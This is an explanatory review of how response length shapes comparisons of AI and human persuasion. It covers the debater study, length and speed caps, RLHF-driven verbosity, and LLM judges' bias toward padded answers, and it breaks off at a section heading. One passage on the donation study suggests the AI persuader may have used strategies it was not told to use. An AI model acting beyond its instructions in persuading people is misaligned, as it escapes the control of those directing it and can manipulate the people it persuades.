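# Response length and AI's advantage in persuasion and debate: what length controls show and how to design them

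## Why response length matters when AI is compared with people

Large language models usually write far more than the people researchers compare them with. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked elite competitive debaters and several AI systems to persuade online participants of a position on UK policy in a typed conversation. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Over the median conversation of six exchanges, that comes to roughly 320 words from a debater and 1,760 from an AI system.

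The AI systems also won more agreement, by 4.6 percentage points in the first experiment. But the AI's partners read more than five times as many words, and the extra text could have swayed them for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the arguments. The same doubt applies to debates between AI systems and people, and to rankings of one chatbot against another.

### How researchers measure persuasion

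Persuasive impact is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, relative to a control group. In the debater study, participants first rated a policy position on three scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation, in which a chatbot discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the position again. The impact of a group of persuaders is the difference between their partners' final agreement and the control group's, adjusted for participants' initial ratings. The debaters' impact was 8.3 percentage points.

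The control group shows how much ratings change without any persuasion. People who first give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of AI dialogues with believers in conspiracy theories, belief fell by 1.4 points out of 100 among people who had only chatted with an AI about firefighters, American medicine or the merits of cats and dogs.

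Random assignment determines whether a participant talks to an AI or a person, but it doesn't control how much each persuader writes. Message length therefore changes along with the kind of partner.

Debates and chatbot rankings are decided by votes. In a debate, a judge or an audience hears two sides and names a winner. In tests of language models, a reader sees two answers to the same question and picks one. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers or arguments is better. A vote differs from persuasive impact because a listener can vote for the side that debated better without changing their own opinion.

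Votes can also reflect length bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a longer answer more than its content warrants. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of preferences between answers to clinical cases, winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones but tended to do worse on the safety-critical items of the scoring rubric.

### Counting words and claims

Response length is the number of words in one message, and total length is the number of words a persuader writes in the whole conversation. Response delay is the time between one side's message and the other side's reply. Throughput is how fast a persuader produces text, which depends on both length and delay. For example, 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute. The claim count is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Claims per 100 words is the claim count divided by total length,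 multiplied by 100.

An invented message about bus lanes might read, "The city opened four bus lanes in 2019. Average journey times on those routes fell by six minutes. I think that makes them worth keeping." It has 25 words and a claim count of two, because a fact-checker could look up the first two sentences, while the last is an opinion.

This padded version is twice as long but still contains two claims: "There is a lot to weigh up here, so let me take it step by step. The city opened four bus lanes in 2019. Average journey times on those routes fell by six minutes, and that is the kind of thing that matters. I think that makes them worth keeping."

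Here is a fuller one, which also has 50 words but makes four claims: "The city opened four bus lanes in 2019. Average journey times on those routes fell by six minutes. Passenger numbers rose by a tenth in the first year. Car journeys along the same four roads took no longer than they had done before. I think that makes them worth keeping."

With some invented response delays, and each message standing as the persuader's only reply, the measures come out like this:

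| Message | Words | Delay | Throughput (words a minute) | Claim count | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 | 50 s | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Padded | 50 | 100 s | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Fuller | 50 | 20 s | 150 | 4 | 8 |

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses "information density" to mean the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues use "claim density" for the same count. Neither measure divides by the number of words, so the fuller bus-lane message counts as twice as dense as the short one, even though both make the same number of claims per word. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* links each additional claim to 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, but this result concerns how many claims a persuader makes and is little evidence about how concisely they are made.

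The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues, the AI in its ordinary form wrote 1,226 words per conversation and made about 26 claims, or 2.15 per 100 words. When told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words and made about 18 claims, or 3.02 per 100 words. When told to persuade without facts or reasoning, it wrote 829 words but made only about seven claims. Word count is therefore a poor stand-in for claim count. Claim count has its own limits, since a trivial fact counts as much as a decisive one.

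### What the extra words can carry

A longer message may contain more relevant information, as the fuller bus-lane message does. If readers change their opinions more because of that information, they are responding to the message's content, and its extra length is a by-product.

A longer answer may also contain the same information in more words. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers to test for this. One short answer reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer version uses 41 words to describe the same three benefits, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". But it is hard to add length without adding information, and the longer version also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, some of which a reader could fairly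 count as new.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tried to separate the effects of information and padding by testing LLM judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter without adding facts; in the other, the longer answer was complete and the shorter was truncated. Three of the judges favoured the padded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. The same three chose the complete answer 88 to 100 percent of the time. A judge can evidently recognise completeness and still reward padding, so a count of how often the longer answer wins will mix the two effects.

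A longer answer can also appear to show more effort or expertise. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a model's answer was to be right and varied the length of the accompanying explanation. With GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. Across all three models tested, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing, readers of long explanations scored 0.54, against 0.57 for readers who saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect.

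Length is a misleading sign of reasoning quality only when the extra words are padding or merely make the writer seem expert. More relevant information is a real advantage, even if it comes more from knowing many facts and typing fast than from skill in argument.

In a live conversation, it is harder to separate the effect of what is said from the appearance of expertise, because one claim can persuade in more than one way. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why persuaders who make more claims persuade more, and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In that last case, the claims would persuade by giving an appearance of expertise, even though each one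 can be fact-checked.

### Two questions that comparisons confuse

A charity choosing between a chatbot and volunteers who write to donors wants to know which would persuade more in actual use. If the chatbot raises more money because it writes more, the charity still benefits from the extra money. An unrestricted comparison, in which each side writes as much as it normally would, tests this.

A researcher who wants to know whether AI systems have become better at choosing and building arguments needs a length-matched comparison, because that question is closer to which side persuades more per word. Without length limits, an advantage that came from typing speed would be attributed to better arguments. In a length-matched comparison, both sides write about the same number of words, either because the study requires it or because the analyst selects messages of similar length.

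Comparing AI with people at its natural length answers a different question from comparing them under human limits on length and speed, and it is a mistake to use one answer for the other. An AI system out-persuades champion debaters at its natural length, but this does not show that it reasons better than they do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had no lead over coached debaters once it was held to human length and speed, but a campaign that deploys a chatbot does not have to impose those limits.

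Both kinds of comparison also depend on easily overlooked design choices. What counts as "normal" use depends partly on how the chat window is designed. In the debater study, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. The researchers concede that this may have slowed people who could otherwise have pasted in prepared answers. A campaigner at a desk would surely do so. A length-matched result holds only for the length tested. Fifty words a message is natural for a person typing but an odd constraint for a model, and the reverse is true at three hundred.

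Dividing impact by word count does not remove the effect of length. Suppose a persuader moves readers four points with 100 words and six points with 400. The ratio drops from 4 points per 100 words to 1.5, even though the persuader's skill hasn't changed. The ratio favors whoever writes less whenever later words add less impact than earlier ones.

### Why language models write long answers

Much of the explanation lies in how developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The usual formula, which Bharadwaj and colleagues set out, makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference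 between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people chose the longer answer somewhat more often than not, length helps to predict their choices, so the reward model will score longer answers higher even though length is not an explicit criterion. Training then pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, and adding another paragraph is often easier than producing a better argument.

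Recent work shows a slight bias toward longer answers growing from human preference data to reward models to the models trained with them. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on data with, by its account, no explicit preference for length, but the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a standard method, and its average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word fragments that models process). With a modified reward, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so this kind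 of training doesn't have to produce long answers.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, but this can still teach the model to write longer answers. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this encourages verbosity whenever the chosen answers are systematically longer.

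Developers have known about the problem since the first popular chatbots. In its 2022 launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI called the model "often excessively verbose" and attributed this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that answers in a question-answering task grew from 100 to 230 tokens under RLHF. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that scored only length, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56 percent of simulated comparisons, against 58 percent with the real reward model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that direct preference optimization also lengthened answers. Training on data with a small preference for longer answers produced a model whose answers were twice as long on average.

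Verbosity still varies between AI systems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related bias in every reward model it tested, but in some newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, the bias was reversed, and concise wrong answers could outscore correct ones. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as a request for a capital city or a one-line command. The typical amount of surplus text varied about tenfold between models. The earlier work they review also suggests a cause outside preference training, because models tend to write more when they are uncertain, and the wordier answers are often less accurate.

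Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI persuaders to rely on providing information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, that kind of instruction led one version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The length of the AI replies, 294 words each, was probably due partly to the researchers' instructions and partly to how the models learned to write.

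## Experiments that limit AI to human length and speed

In the second of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much of AI's lead depends on long, fast replies by capping the AI at the debaters' typical message length and speed. Its lead disappeared. Length may not have been the reason, though, because the cap changed several things at once and the debaters in the comparison were unusually well prepared.

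The researchers first released the paper in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The new title limits the claim to text-based dialogue. AI's leads on political attitudes and the result of the cap are the same in both versions. In the new version, AI's lead in a study of charitable giving is 14.7 percentage points, up from 10.8, and the researchers have added a follow-up with participants five to ten months after the conversations. The figures for the cap come from ratings that participants gave immediately after the conversations.

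### How the studies worked

The first three studies concerned political attitudes. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each conversation was about one of ten UK policy positions. Every position included a drawback, such as that the UK should abolish the two-child benefit cap, even if it increases welfare spending. Other positions concerned the monarchy, assisted suicide, the state pension age and the return of the Parthenon Marbles.

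The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Human persuaders logged on at the same hours as the AI, so that both were available whenever a participant arrived. The two sides took strict turns. A conversation lasted two to ten turns, and the participant could end it any time after the second. Participants could come back for up to five conversations, each on a new issue.

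To estimate the impact of each group of persuaders, the researchers fitted a model with this structure:

final rating = initial rating + issue + group + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant

The group term is the group's persuasive impact. The last two terms account for some persuaders being better than others and some participants being easier to persuade. Without them, the results would look more precise than they are. In Study 1, 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, which provides much less information about debaters in general than if each conversation had involved a different debater.

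In Study 1, 5.0 percent of participants left before giving a final rating, as did 4.3 percent in Study 2. Human persuaders lost more participants than AI did. If the people who left were the ones a persuader had annoyed, the results would overstate how effective that persuader was. The researchers therefore used Lee bounds, a method that recalculated AI's lead over humans under extreme assumptions about who had left, and the lead stayed above zero.

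### AI's lead over laypeople, canvassers and debaters

The human persuaders ranged from people with no warning of the task to world champions with three weeks' notice.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Impact (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no notice | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
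| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The selected laypeople qualified through a three-week tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 persuasive conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition; four had been world champions and eleven continental champions. The debaters also chose the ten issues by voting for the positions they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same issues.

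Weak financial incentives probably don't explain AI's lead over the stronger groups. The four best performers in each of these groups won between £250 and £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation. This was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. Random laypeople had much less reason to try hard, with £10 for the top tenth and nothing for the rest.

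Hackenburg and colleagues report AI's lead over elite debaters as both 4.6 and 6.0 points because the two figures use different AI conversations. In the table, each group's impact and AI's lead over it add up to 12.8 or 12.9 points, so all four leads seem to use a single estimate of AI's impact, pooled across the three studies. To analyse coaching and the cap, the researchers estimated AI's impact separately for each study. They compared the debaters only with the AI systems that ran alongside them in Study 1, which did better than the pooled average, at about 14.3 points by the same addition. The 6.0 is the better measure of the debaters' deficit because software randomly assigned participants to either the debaters or those AI systems, but the 4.6 is more convenient for comparing one group of people with another.

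AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. In the first two studies, the highest estimated impact for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. These individual estimates are rough because each person held few conversations, about 18 for a debater in Study 1 and about eight for a random layperson. The method compensates by pulling each person's figure toward the group average.

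The debaters' results also differed surprisingly little. The model estimated the spread of ability among them as zero, so the researchers substituted 0.7 points, a figure from all the human groups combined. Debaters at this level may be equally good at persuading strangers in typed conversation. Alternatively, a 54-word message may be too short for differences in skill to show much, in which case a test at that length would also have trouble detecting a better AI.

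### Coaching the debaters

In Study 2, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Then they argued the same issues again for the same rewards.

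The coached debaters wrote about ten more words per message (19 percent) and made about 50 percent more fact-checkable claims. Their impact rose by only 1.0 point (95 percent confidence interval: −0.5 to +2.5), so coaching may have had no effect on impact.

AI's lead over the debaters narrowed by 1.9 points, from 6.0 in Study 1 to 4.1 in Study 2. The debaters improved by 1.0 point, so the remaining 0.9, about half of the narrowing, must have come from AI doing slightly worse in Study 2.

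### The cap on words and speed

Other participants in Study 2 talked to a capped AI, which had targets of 51 words per message and 92 seconds before each reply, close to the debaters' averages in Study 1.

The delay was easy to impose. Software drew each one at random from a bell curve with the extreme values cut off. Length was harder, because language models follow a word limit only loosely: some wrote more than the prompt asked for and others less. Cutting every message off at the fifty-first word would have left broken sentences. So the researchers matched the average length over the whole study, and reset the number in each model's prompt every day according to how it had done so far:

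ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the planned sample already collected, and ℓ is the length to ask for next.

Suppose a model has completed 40 percent of its conversations and has averaged 60 words a message, against a target of 51. The formula sets the next requested length at (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model then averaged exactly 45 words for the remaining conversations, its final average would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. If it instead averages 50 words over the next 20 percent of conversations, its overall average is 56.7 words with 60 percent done, and the next requested length falls to 42.5.

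The corrections become more severe toward the end because fewer conversations remain to offset earlier errors. A model still averaging 56 words with 90 percent of its sample complete would have to write six-word messages for the rest of the study. The daily resets are partly meant to prevent this by correcting errors while they are small.

Matching average length this way still lets individual messages vary in length, which can affect the result. Suppose a 20-word message moves readers 2 points, a 50-word message 4 points and an 80-word message 5 points. A model that alternates between 20 and 80 words averages 50 words, but its average effect is 3.5 points instead of 4. Human debaters also vary their length, so the problem arises only if the AI's message lengths varied by a different amount than theirs.

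### What happened to the lead

AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points without the cap and 0.0 with it. Uncapped AI beat capped AI by 4.2 points, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.5. Software assigned participants to the two versions at random, so the cap as a whole clearly made the AI less persuasive.

The estimated difference of 0.0 has a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6, so the capped AI could still have been 1.6 points ahead, about two-fifths of its original lead, or behind by a similar amount. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the two were equal. That would take an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.

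The AI also kept most of its impact. At 51 words a message, it writes about 306 words over a conversation of six exchanges, compared with roughly 1,760 without the cap. Its text fell by more than four-fifths, but its impact fell by only about three-tenths, from around 13.8 points to around 9.7 (both figures are sums of the reported impacts and leads). The first few hundred words evidently accounted for most of the persuasion. The remaining 1,450 or so, together with the faster replies, added the four points that separated AI from the best-prepared people in the study.

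Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's edge likely comes from how fast it produces text. This is a reasonable reading of the comparison with coached debaters, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is due to length.

### Length, delay and the number of turns

The researchers shortened the AI's messages and slowed its replies in only one study, and they made both changes in the same condition. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says they were able to "pin down the two key factors" behind AI's success in all the tests.

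Slow replies could have made the AI either less or more persuasive. Each reply took 92 seconds, so a conversation of average length under the cap involved nearly ten minutes of waiting, and participants may have lost interest or forgotten the thread. But a delay can also make a partner seem more human or a reply seem considered. If the effects of delay and length simply add, and waiting lowered the AI's impact by one point, shorter messages account for 3.2 points of the 4.2-point drop. If waiting instead raised its impact by one point, shorter messages lowered it by 5.2. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed at least one more condition, with either short messages sent at once or long ones sent slowly.

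The cap did not equalise total length either. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the capped AI and 4.7 with the debaters. Coaching had meanwhile lengthened the debaters' messages to about 61 words, while the AI's target was still based on their messages from before coaching. These differences partly offset each other, so the capped AI wrote about 326 words per conversation, at 51 words a turn, and the coached debaters wrote about 290. On this estimate the AI wrote around 13 percent more text, far closer to parity than the original ratio of more than five to one.

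It isn't clear that the researchers should have equalized the number of turns. Participants could leave after the second turn, so a longer conversation may mean the persuader held their interest. If so, cutting the AI's conversations short would remove some of its skill along with its extra words, but leaving them alone counts both toward its advantage. The conversations also differed in how much information they contained. The capped AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made fewer than five, a figure calculated from their reported gain.

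### What participants noticed

After each conversation, participants rated their partner on seven items. The cap caused the largest drops in ratings of how strong the partner's arguments seemed and how much the participant had learned, about 11.8 points each. It also lowered ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, and raised ratings of how human the partner seemed by 7.5.

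Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the cap mainly removed information. The pattern fits that interpretation, because if people had simply disliked waiting, their enjoyment should have dropped at least as much as their learning. It is also less likely that the capped AI lost influence by seeming cold or robotic, since participants found it more human than the uncapped version.

The ratings are weaker evidence about why people changed their minds. People who have just been persuaded have a reason to call the arguments strong, so the fall in that rating may be a result of the fall in persuasion rather than its cause. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood also dropped by six or seven points, which is large enough that some of the lost persuasion may have come from people liking the slower, sparser conversation less.

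### Whether the tie was a fair match

The debaters had far more chance to adapt to short messages than the AI did. By the end of Study 2, they had had about 16 hours of paid preparation and about 25 practice or earlier conversations, all at their own length. The AI was given only a target length and its usual instruction to rely on information, an instruction taken from research that didn't hold AI to a human word limit. In 51 words, answering one objection well may be better than listing facts. An AI with instructions designed for short messages might have beaten the debaters, so the tie doesn't show the most that AI can do at human length.

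The platform also held back the human debaters by banning them from pasting text or typing while they waited, and the AI's 92-second target matches the resulting delay. If a platform let people draft ahead, a cap set to match them would be looser. Both sides would probably do better, but it is hard to guess which would gain more.

The experiment also reduced the AI's speed and length without testing what would happen if a person were given the same advantages. A debater who could produce 294 words in a second might still lack the facts to fill them. The coaching results are weak evidence of this, since coached debaters wrote about 20% more words and made about 50% more claims but were not clearly more persuasive. However, that increase in length is very small compared with the AI's fivefold advantage.

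### How much of the lead over other people would remain

The capped AI matched the coached debaters, who had the largest impact of any human group, at 9.7 points. Random laypeople had an impact of 4.7 points, so the tie with coached debaters doesn't imply a tie with people in general. Nobody randomised participants between the capped AI and laypeople, but the published figures allow two rough estimates of how far the AI would have led them.

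The last two columns estimate the capped AI's lead over each group, in percentage points, by combining results from separate studies. One estimate subtracts the group's impact from the capped AI's 9.7. The other subtracts the 4.2 points lost to the cap from AI's published lead over the group.

| Persuaders | AI's lead without the cap | Capped AI's lead, from impacts | Capped AI's lead, from the cost of the cap |
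|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Elite debaters before coaching | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The two methods' estimates differ by about a point because AI did better in Study 2 than on average across the three studies. Neither estimate has a proper confidence interval, and every input is uncertain by a point or two, so the smaller figures could easily be zero. The estimate for random laypeople is more reliable. Between 49 and 61 percent of AI's lead over them would remain, which is four or five points, and only a large error could reduce that to zero.

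The AI's remaining lead may not reflect better reasoning. The random laypeople had no notice, no practice and little money at stake, and they argued about issues that debaters had picked to suit debaters. Differences in knowledge and effort could therefore explain some of the gap. The cap also matched the debaters' length and speed. If ordinary people write shorter messages than debaters, a cap set to their level would restrict the AI more, and its lead would shrink further.

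Based on these figures, length and speed can account for all of AI's advantage over highly trained people and perhaps half of its advantage over untrained people. Most published comparisons use untrained people, so a length cap might not erase AI's advantage in those studies.

### The donation study

Study 4 measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system, a canvasser or a control chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI system was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

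In the revised paper, participants donated 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus with AI than with the canvassers, or about 15 pence more each. The June version put the gap at 10.8 points, with AI 17.2 points above the control group and the canvassers 6.4 points above it. By either figure, AI raised considerably more money. The main text reports no condition that capped the length or speed of AI's replies, so the study can't show how much of AI's lead depended on them being long or fast.

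The result for political attitudes is a poor guide to donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that information-dense conversations were good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. If information does less to change behaviour, shortening the AI's replies might reduce its effect on donations less than it reduced its effect on attitudes. It might also reduce it more, if long replies raise money in some other way, such as by making the appeal seem serious.

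Participants' ratings in this study are also a reason to be cautious about the ratings in Study 2. The researchers asked about seven ways a conversation might encourage giving, from stirring emotion to helping someone plan a donation. They had told the AI to use only one, information about a donation's impact. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven, with the widest gap, 15.0 points, on planning. The AI may have used strategies it wasn't told to use, or people who like a conversation may rate everything about it more highly. If the second explanation is right, the ratings are weak evidence of which strategy worked.

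### Criticism of the experiments

In *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a former competitive debater finds the evidence mixed because AI beats elite debaters when both have the same amount of time, but not when both also have the same speed and message length. The essay leaves open which comparison is fair.

Competitive debate gives each side equal preparation time without internet access and limits how long a speech may last, but it doesn't limit how many words a speaker fits in. According to the same essay, it was fashionable around 2021 and 2022 to speak very fast and make many arguments that were hard to follow. Debaters evidently regard a high rate of argument as part of the game, at least when people produce it, so a cap on the AI's speed removes something that the sport has sometimes rewarded.

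Using text may also have disadvantaged the human experts, since debaters train to give speeches in front of judges and canvassers talk to people for a living. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do relatively better by voice, on video or face to face, but they also cite earlier research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text. Speech would also limit length, because listeners can take in only so many words a minute. An AI talking at a normal pace would lose most of its speed advantage even without a cap.

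*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the world at large. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing attention and influencing large groups, as well as changing one person's mind in a dialogue. Message length may have little to do with success at some of these. A typed conversation with a stranger on an assigned topic is close to the ideal setting for someone who writes quickly and knows many facts.

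Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that the main obstacle is getting people's attention, and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign would pay between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter with a language model, against $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. AI is still cheaper on that estimate, but by much less than its typing speed would suggest, because most of the expense is in finding people to talk to.

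This objection also applies to the effect of length. The extra words helped the AI in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, with participants who earned about £12 an hour. Those participants had more reason to read a 294-word reply to the end than someone who receives one from a stranger on a messaging app.

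## Studies in which both sides write messages of the same length

The cap in the debater study changed both message length and response speed. An older, simpler kind of experiment separates the two by having participants read one finished message, written by an AI or a person, and then rate a policy. Response delay can't affect the result because participants don't wait for a reply, and researchers can ask the AI and the human writers for the same number of words.

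In these experiments AI has usually been about as persuasive as people, though the two sides rarely wrote exactly the same amount. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel et al., 2025) compared GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with ordinary people. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 24 models against human messages that had already proved persuasive.

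| Experiment | Words requested | AI's words | Human words | AI's lead (pp, with 95% confidence interval where available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, Study 1 | about 200 | 189 | 158 | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Bai and colleagues, Study 2 | about 250 | 285 | 242 | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, consultants | AI about 187, consultants under 200 | 171 | 186 | 3.0 arguing for a position, 2.4 arguing against |
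| Hackenburg and colleagues, model size | AI about 200 | 150–250 | 150–250 | no model significantly ahead |

The AI wrote nearly 20 percent more than the ordinary people and 8 percent less than the consultants. These gaps are small compared with the one in the debater study, where the AI's messages were more than five times as long.

### Ordinary people against GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

In November and December 2022, Bai and colleagues ran three experiments in which 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The first experiment was about banning smoking in public places, and the second was about banning assault weapons. For each, the researchers gave a model and people on Prolific the same request and collected 50 messages from each side. The person who wrote the most persuasive message would win $100. The third experiment tested GPT-3.5 on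 four other policies, including a carbon tax, but had no human messages for comparison.

People wrote less than the researchers asked for, even though the survey rejected anything under 125 words in the first experiment and 200 in the second, and GPT-3.5 wrote more. The essays therefore differed in length as well as content, although Robb Willer, one of the researchers, says in Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that "the only thing that varied was the content of the essays".

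Matching the lengths probably wouldn't have revealed a large difference. If impact rose in proportion to length, which is a generous assumption, 19 percent more words would have raised the effect of people's messages about the smoking ban from 3.4 points to 4.0. The AI, at 3.6, would then have trailed by 0.4 points instead of leading by 0.3. On assault weapons, the same correction would put the AI about one point behind instead of half a point. Both corrected differences fall within the original confidence intervals.

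Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. In the first experiment, the results were 25 times more likely if AI and people were equally persuasive than if they differed. In the second, they were 23 times more likely. This is better evidence of equal persuasiveness than a non-significant difference alone, although a Bayes factor depends on how large a difference is expected under the alternative hypothesis.

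Readers rated the AI about 3.6 points better informed and 3.5 points more logical than the human writers, and rated the human writers 9.4 points more inclined to tell stories. The AI's apparent expertise didn't give it an overall advantage, perhaps because people's stories offset it.

### Political consultants against GPT-4

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked eight consultants for messages of less than 200 words, found that these averaged 187, and then asked GPT-4 for about 187. According to the supplement, GPT-4 averaged only 171 words with the plain prompt. The consultants' messages were therefore slightly longer on average, so any benefit from extra length would have gone to them.

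The 4,955 participants each read one message on each of three issues: vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. Some messages argued for a position and others against it. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 would persuade better if it wrote as a Democrat or a Republican, and on the whole it didn't. The simplest comparison with the consultants uses GPT-4 without a party role, which was more persuasive than they were by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance.

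GPT-4 wrote slightly less than the experts and persuaded more, which is some evidence that length doesn't fully explain its advantage. The consultants' politics may also have contributed, since all eight were Democrats and most of GPT-4's lead came from right-leaning messages. Its lead averaged 4.6 points on the three right-leaning positions and 0.8 on the three left-leaning ones, where none of the leads was statistically significant.

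Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the consultants had made less effort when arguing against their own side. The consultants' right-leaning messages averaged 184 words and their left-leaning ones 188, so the researchers concluded that lower effort was not an obvious explanation. But length is a poor test of effort here, because a professional asked for up to 200 words can fill the space without looking for the best argument. The researchers also accept that the consultants may have been worse at defending views they opposed. The left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer comparison, and on those the AI and the consultants were close.

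The small number of messages adds uncertainty. The consultants wrote 18, or three for each position, so one weak message could noticeably lower their average. In the model-size study, the persuasive impact of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the messages here varied as much, a comparison of nine from each side would have a standard error of 3.4 × √(1/9 + 1/9), or 1.6 points, from the choice of messages alone. GPT-4's 3.0-point lead is less than twice that. The true standard error may be lower, because the 3.4 comes partly from small models that wrote some very poor messages.

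The consultants were also working in an unfamiliar format. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that political professionals may be more used to writing slogans and full speeches, and may spend weeks working on a message with other people.

### Larger models at a fixed length

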